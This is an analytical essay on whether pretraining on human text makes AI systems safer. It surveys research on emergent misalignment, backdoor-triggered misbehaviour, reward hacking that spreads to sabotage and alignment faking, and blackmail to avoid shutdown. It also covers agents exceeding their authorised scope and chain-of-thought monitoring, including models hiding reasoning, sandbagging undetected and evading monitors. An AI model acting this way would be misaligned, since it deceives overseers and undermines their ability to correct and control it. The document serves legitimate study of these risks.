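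There is better evidence that training can use what models know. The scoring model in reinforcement learning from human preferences is usually a pretrained language model with an added output that produces a single number. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point means 73%. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models with about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, a tiny amount of data next to the hundreds of billions of tokens in pretraining. The comparisons couldn't have taught the model English, or what makes a summary misleading, from scratch. They mostly taught it which of its existing distinctions to report. This supports Barnett on usability, within the limits that Gao and colleagues found.

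### Narrow training, broad misconduct

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence about guidance. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to requests for coding help with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a wider set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected questions.

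Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a certain phrase. That model misbehaved only when the phrase was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

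In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause and found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misconduct. Fine-tuning those models on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

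An optimist could point out that the model seems to represent "bad character" as something general, so good behavior trained in a few areas might spread just as widely. The repair also took little training. A pessimist could reply that the same experiments show how easily good conduct can be undone. The fine-tuned model still had its knowledge of right and wrong, since it had to draw on that knowledge to behave badly in so many different ways. The results are therefore strong evidence that using knowledge of human values to predict text is separate from being guided by those values. They also suggest that pretraining links the two closely enough for small amounts of training to have large effects, in either direction.

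### Changing what models read about AI

Human text includes a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers, along with a growing literature on how AI might deceive people. If models learn from text how an AI behaves, some of that writing could be self-fulfilling.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in what it contained about AI, then gave them situations where an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained without discussion of AI and 51% for one trained with added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI. It was 9% for a model trained with added documents about AI behaving well in high-stakes situations. Post-training reduced these differences but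 didn't eliminate them.

The experiment is unusually informative because it varied the pretraining data directly. It suggests that including examples of good behaviour works better than leaving the subject out. But choosing an option in a written scenario is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

Anthropic researchers had found a related effect in 2025, in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They continued pretraining a model on synthetic documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat for reward but never demonstrated cheating. The model became more sycophantic and sometimes reasoned deceptively. Ordinary post-training removed the most severe behaviours, though some milder effects remained.

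These results weaken any simple claim that human text makes a model safe. A model learns both kindness and cruelty from the same text, and it needs to represent both to predict what people write. A model trained only on wholesome documents might also be worse at recognising fraud. But developers have far more control over training text than over the physical world or an agent's own experience.

### Post-training as choosing a character

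*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, offers an explanation that fits most of these findings. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example makes the model more likely to play characters who would have responded that way.

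One can write this, as an idealisation, with Bayes' rule:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that the assistant is an honest programmer and 10% that it is a malicious one. An honest programmer would add an unrequested security hole to someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure example, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability of the malicious programmer rises to about 85%. A second example raises it above 99%. But if a teacher had asked for the insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly change. This matches what Betley and colleagues saw when the insecure code was requested for a computer security class. Real fine-tuning is much less clear-cut, as the misaligned model still gave acceptable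 answers most of the time.

If the account is roughly right, developers start with a large stock of human characters and have to select a decent one, which looks much easier than building a conscience from nothing. But the stock also includes many manipulators and fanatics, and developers can select one of those by accident through their training data. A good character may also be unstable, because fiction has many trusted characters who turn out to have been lying.

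Marks and colleagues leave open how fully the assistant character explains the network's behaviour. The network might have no aims of its own and simply run the character, in which case the character's values are what matter. Or it might have its own aims and play the assistant only while that is useful. The network would behave similarly in most tests either way, so we can't tell which is true from good behaviour alone.

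### Leike's optimism

Jan Leike, who co-led alignment research at OpenAI until 2024 and now works at Anthropic, has made the best-known case that this starting point is an advantage. In December 2022, he pointed out that researchers had once expected general intelligence to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would have known almost nothing about people. Language models, he argued, start with detailed knowledge of human preferences and don't pursue goals of their own before further training. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called recent developments "pretty favourable to alignment".

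He was more worried in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning began to cheat on programming tests and lie to users. By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the Claude models of four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still, about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Simple additions to the training data had nearly eliminated one type of misconduct, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

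Leike calls the audits very imperfect. The objection from the hospital example applies to them, because developers use them to guide training and the judge is a language model. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike thinks this effect was fairly small, at least for Anthropic's models, because removing a dataset that encouraged such recognition made Opus 4.5 less suspicious of tests and better behaved. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from the company that makes the model.

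Leike doesn't think the same methods will work on a superintelligence. People can still read and understand what current models do, and Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks where good work is hard to recognise. He plans to build a model about as good at alignment research as people are, check its work, and have it work on aligning a superintelligence. That way, today's judges would not have to withstand a superhuman search. One reader objected that many copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human scientists correct each other partly because they err in different ways. Leike also concedes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude, which would have the same pretrained knowledge of human values.

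Others inside the field accept his description of current models but are less reassured. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, rates most current models as pretty well aligned. Its author would find it hard to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those of a typical person. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) still described models as "somewhat aligned", with surprising failures in real use. Even so, the mood has become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes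 human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January.

How far such estimates should fall depends on why current models behave well. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* expresses trust in them mostly because their abilities are too limited for them to seize power if they tried. It adds that even if a model is pleasant and understands moral philosophy, long reinforcement learning could still produce a system with other aims.

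## Would the safety advantage survive reinforcement learning or a new architecture?

Steven Byrnes doubts that anything models learn from human text would keep a superintelligence safe. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the essay behind his sealed-box test, he accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless. But unless someone first invents new safety techniques, he expects a superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies.

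### Byrnes's argument

Impressive feats, such as founding a company and running it for years, almost never happen by chance. Byrnes asks how a system could find the actions that achieve them, and argues in four steps:

1. A system finds such actions either by imitating people or by consequentialist search, which looks for whatever actions bring about the outcomes its objective favours.
2. An imitator has roughly human restraint, because most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless.
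3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge, so superintelligence requires search.
4. Search is ruthless unless somebody designs it not to be, and nobody knows how to do that.

This applies both to a new paradigm and to a language model modified to learn without limit. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm, but says his conclusion hardly depends on that. If he is right, keeping the transformer wouldn't preserve the safety advantage.

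Several readers asked how Byrnes knows that imitation and the pursuit of a goal are the only two ways to find good actions. One pointed out that people also constantly learn from surprises. Byrnes replies that surprises change what people believe but don't determine what they do. That is a fair answer, but a bigger problem is that current models combine the two methods. RLVR rewards results, but it starts from a model trained to imitate and mostly strengthens steps that model could already take. Such a mixture might be only slightly ruthless, or ruthless only in some situations.

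The second premise fits how current models usually behave. However, human text also describes ruthless people, and fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o act like similar characters. Another reader argues that ordinary people often become ruthless when they have a lot of power. If so, an accurate imitation of a person might behave well as an office assistant but badly with more power than anyone has ever had.

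There is still little evidence on the third premise. Even if OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics manuscripts are correct, they won't show that imitation alone is enough, because the model was presumably also trained with rewards for correct results.

### Is search ruthless by default?

The main evidence for the fourth premise comes from older reinforcement learning, where agents often exploited mistakes in their objectives. In one example from a 2020 DeepMind collection, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down instead.

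Byrnes thinks search does the same to moral objectives. An objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He doesn't object to ruthless search in chess or chip design, where a system can do little harm by pursuing its objective too well.

People are a counterexample, since they make plans and pursue goals but usually aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. He hopes developers will find an equivalent, and "by default" means only that nobody has found one yet.

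One reader suggested that other AI systems could judge whether a model's behaviour is honest, much as people's opinions of one another shaped human evolution. Byrnes replies that a ruthless system can copy any honest behaviour that earns a high score and behave dishonestly wherever the judge wouldn't notice. Rewards based on behaviour alone therefore can't favour real honesty over a perfect imitation of it, and they favour dishonesty wherever the judge makes mistakes.

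This argument assumes that the judge can't read the system's reasoning. It also shows only that honesty and pretence can earn equal rewards, in which case the result may depend on where training starts. The reward creates no incentive to change a model that is already honest and already earns the highest score.

### Could human-like goals persist?

Some of Byrnes's readers therefore expect human-like goals to survive reinforcement learning. One thought it more than 50% likely that character training, which teaches a model particular values and habits, would keep AI systems decent even as they became good scientists or entrepreneurs, but was less confident about superintelligence. People also learn by pursuing smaller goals chosen to fit their values, and they often notice when the results conflict with those values.

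Byrnes argues that enough learning would dilute the effect of pretraining. As a rough illustration, if each round of learning replaced 5% of the influences on a model's behaviour, pretraining would account for 60% of those influences after 10 rounds and 0.6% after 100. If a fifth of each update came from character training, character training's share of the influences would stay near a fifth however long the process ran, so mixing it in looks like a good remedy.

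Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working. It often relies on a model following a statement such as "I will be honest" with honest behaviour, because that is what usually follows such statements in human text. If everyone who wrote those words went on to lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model drifts from human text, the less reason there is to expect the words to have their usual effect. Developers could use a fixed judge instead, but Byrnes expects that strong training would exploit the judge's mistakes and weak training would fail to correct the drift.

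This is a serious problem for a system that learns for centuries without human input, but less so today, because laboratories can start each generation from human text again and check its behaviour before release. The illustration also oversimplifies dilution, since a rule against lying could still block a dishonest plan even if few updates concerned lying.

### Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment

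Anthropic tested something close to this in 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to exit the program early with a code that signalled success, so the tests appeared to pass.

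The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also became worse on every misalignment test, although no one had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

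Ordinary safety training only partly repaired this. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training, but it was still misaligned in many tasks where it acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better:

- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting

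Inoculation prompting, which tells the model that cheating is allowed, reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. This fits the idea that training selects a character, because cheating with permission is little evidence of a dishonest character.

The experiment shows that starting from human text doesn't protect a model from learning bad behaviour through rewards. But it is only weak evidence for ruthless search, because the sabotage earned no reward. The model seems to have generalised from cheating to other misconduct, probably through associations it learned in pretraining. An agent trained without human text might cheat just as much without becoming malicious in this way, though it wouldn't have learned any kindness from text either. The researchers also made cheating more likely than usual by supplying the tricks and choosing vulnerable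 tasks.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers can't treat reward hacking as a set of isolated bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking in the changes to a model's weights. The direction of those changes shifted much more in runs where the model cheated than in clean runs. When they restricted training to directions found in clean runs, the model started cheating later on mathematics problems and its performance on the real task held up better.

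In 2026, agents built on leading language models exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stricter isolation and wider monitoring that followed the July attack on Hugging Face. These agents had all been pretrained on human text, so the incidents show that such pretraining does not guarantee that an agent will stay within its authorised scope. They provide little evidence about whether another architecture would be safer, because no equally capable agent without such pretraining exists for comparison.

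In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In its reasoning, Astra often acknowledged the task's limits before going beyond them. The rate fell substantially when the testers specified that everything not listed was out of scope, so ambiguity explains some of the failures. But Astra clearly understood the limits that it acknowledged and then crossed.

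### What would a new design keep?

Knowledge of human values comes mainly from the training text, so replacing attention need not remove it. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Pretraining on human text | Readable reasoning | Source of goals | Use of present interpretability methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with RLVR | Yes | Usually, in the chain of thought | Characters in the text, then post-training | Most were developed for it |
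| Hybrid or state-space model | Yes, if developers use the same text | Much the same | Much the same | Many work, but those that trace attention need changes |
| Diffusion language model | Yes, if developers use the same text | Possible, though the model may write the steps out of order | Much the same | Many should apply, but they must follow several rounds of changes |
| Looped or latent-reasoning model | Usually | Less, because more happens between written words | Much the same | Researchers can read the vectors, but their meaning may change between loops |
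| JEPA that plans by search | Often video or images instead | None in words, but people can inspect the plan and its predicted cost | An objective that developers write, perhaps with learned parts | Possible for known physical quantities, harder for abstract ideas |
| Agent that learns from its own experience | Optional | Only if it learns to reason in language | Rewards from the results of actions | Uncertain, because its concepts may have no human names |

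LLaDA, a diffusion model, trains on ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect it to learn less about people's moral judgements than a conventional model does. Researchers have rarely tested this directly, but hybrids and diffusion models score about as well as transformers on tests of general knowledge. They can also go through the same post-training.

An agent that learns from experience may lose this advantage, but it doesn't have to. Silver and Sutton's proposal allows an agent to begin with human data, as AlphaProof did. The advantage would be missing from the start if developers omitted human text, and it might fade if the agent learned from experience for long enough. Video is an intermediate case, because it shows how people treat one another but seldom includes a judgement of whether they acted rightly.

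A change of architecture would not force interpretability researchers to start again. They use probes, such as the small classifiers that read the Othello board, to detect what a network's internal vectors represent. They use steering to alter those vectors and change the network's behaviour. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried several methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. Most worked, and some worked better when the researchers also used the models' compressed memory.

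An unfamiliar training process may make a model harder to interpret than an unfamiliar network would. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet researchers found many familiar chess concepts in its internal vectors. Others later extracted unfamiliar ideas from it and taught some of them to grandmasters. These results are encouraging, but chess has fixed rules and experts who can test whether a new idea works. Identifying an agent's unfamiliar idea about politics or biology would be much harder.

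### Why readable reasoning helps

Developers can also learn about a reasoning model's plans by reading its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity. The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends that developers consider how each change in training or architecture affects monitorability.

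They argue mainly that a transformer has to write down intermediate steps to solve hard tasks. Information can return to an earlier layer only as a written token, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Pretraining on human language also makes the model likely to write those steps in words people understand. On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning without needing to, and training could remove that tendency.

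A monitor is usually another language model that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack" before cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning caught 95% of its systematic cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. OpenAI's later paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

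The paper behind that work, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears none of the good cases.

A chain of thought can still leave out the real reason for an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit faulty rewards on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments their chains of thought mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

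These results are less damaging to monitoring than they may look. Following a hint takes almost no thought, so the model did not need to write any reasoning down, but a complicated cyberattack probably would require written steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures whether people can follow the reasoning and whether it includes what they would need to reach the answer. However, Korbak and colleagues accept that some serious harms may take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions.

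Training can also teach models to hide their reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalised an agent for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. This makes it risky to use the chain of thought to solve Byrnes's problem of telling honesty from pretence. A judge can learn a lot from the reasoning, but if its verdict is used as a reward, training may make the reasoning look innocent.

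### Why OpenAI's latest model is harder to monitor

In March 2026, models still seemed poor at hiding their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the tested models succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told not to use "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

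By September this had changed. According to Financial Express, when chains of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra managed 60.9%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and went straight to using its tools.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. They found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to evade monitors.

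The same overview describes Astra as better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be correct, but the loss of monitorability makes the improved alignment harder to verify, because researchers partly rely on the chain of thought to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

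Astra's architecture caused a separate dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, describes reports that part of its network uses looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far, as quoted by Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

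In defence, Pachocki said that Astra's depth, the number of processing steps that must happen in sequence, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why this matters, using the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes, with written text between them, and a model with 200 layers needs five. Whether the extra 100 layers are new or repeated makes little difference for monitoring. But a model that could loop through all 1,000 might write nothing until it had finished the plan.

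This is a good defence of limited looping, though outsiders can't check it without more details of the design. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were more concerned about the precedent, since other companies might loop much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard with clear technical limits. Human text provides some protection, because models learn to reason in words partly from text in which people do so. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is why developers can't yet train a model to do all its reasoning in loops.

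Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, partly supports him. Models with better pretraining, measured by prediction error, could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. But in the March study, RLVR had reduced that control by more than a factor of ten, so the effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on the details of training.

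Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It doesn't use a monitor's verdict as the reward, which reduces the risk of teaching the model to fool monitors. Monitorability improved in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is unclear how well this would work on a model as capable as Astra.

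### LeCun's built-in objectives

LeCun would put the safeguards in the objective that a system uses to choose its actions. His 2022 design gives each predicted state s a cost

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

where IC is a fixed cost that developers build in and TC is a learned estimate of future costs. The system searches for actions with a low total cost. The fixed part could include guardrails, such as a rule that a robot holding a knife must not swing its arm when people are nearby. A language model's good behaviour is a tendency that a clever prompt may overcome, whereas these rules would apply to every plan the system considered.

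Safety depends on how the objective treats risk and whether the robot's predictions are accurate. Suppose a robot can finish a job safely in 10 minutes or take a risky shortcut that needs only 4. It chooses the plan with the lowest score, which is one point for each minute plus 100 points multiplied by the predicted probability of hitting somebody. If that probability is 2% for the shortcut, the shortcut scores 4 + 2 = 6 points and the safe plan scores 10, so the robot takes the shortcut. Developers could instead forbid any plan with a risk above some limit. But the limit would work only if the predictions were accurate, and V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions could get the direction of the robot's arm wrong when the camera moved.

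Byrnes has argued that LeCun's design could produce kind AI only if somebody solves a hard, open technical problem. Rules about knives and distances are fairly easy to specify, but nobody knows how to write a cost for harming or deceiving people in general. If a learned model is used to recognise harm instead, the search may find plans that the model misclassifies. The learned cost, TC, could also come to favour things the designers never intended. Byrnes makes a similar objection to Silver and Sutton's plan to adjust an agent's rewards in response to user feedback, because the agent might learn to manipulate the user.

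These objections are strong when applied to a superintelligence but much weaker for a warehouse robot, where simple limits on speed and force already prevent many injuries. LeCun's approach also makes the objective explicit, so people can inspect and change it. For more general tasks, the cost function would probably need a good model of human judgements, and the obvious source for that model is human text.

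### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, would avoid giving the most capable system any goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. When several theories fit the evidence, the system would keep considering all of them to avoid becoming overconfident in one.

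It would also treat text differently from a language model. If a website claims that a medicine is harmless, the system would have to explain why somebody wrote that, perhaps because the medicine is harmless or perhaps because the writer is selling it. A language model can learn this distinction too, but its training rewards it for predicting the sentence, not for deciding whether the claim is true.

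Scientist AI could help human researchers directly, or act as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The threshold would have to be very low. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the threshold allowed them, an average of one action a day would cause harm even if every estimate was correct.

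The most common objection is that people could easily turn such a system into an agent. A user could ask which action would be most likely to make a company rich, carry it out, describe the result and ask again. Software could automate this process. Companies would have a strong incentive to build such software, because customers want AI to do work as well as answer questions. The guardrail version partly avoids the problem by accepting that agents will exist, but it still needs a reliable definition of harm.

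A system without goals may also lack the capability it needs. Scientists choose which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue, and Byrnes regards such choices as actions even when they happen only in thought. If discovering good theories requires these choices, a system designed to avoid goal-seeking would still need some of it. Bengio would reply that the system could pursue a narrow aim, such as finding accurate explanations, without aiming to change the world. The 2025 paper is a research proposal without a large working system, so whether the aim would stay that narrow at high levels of capability remains untested.
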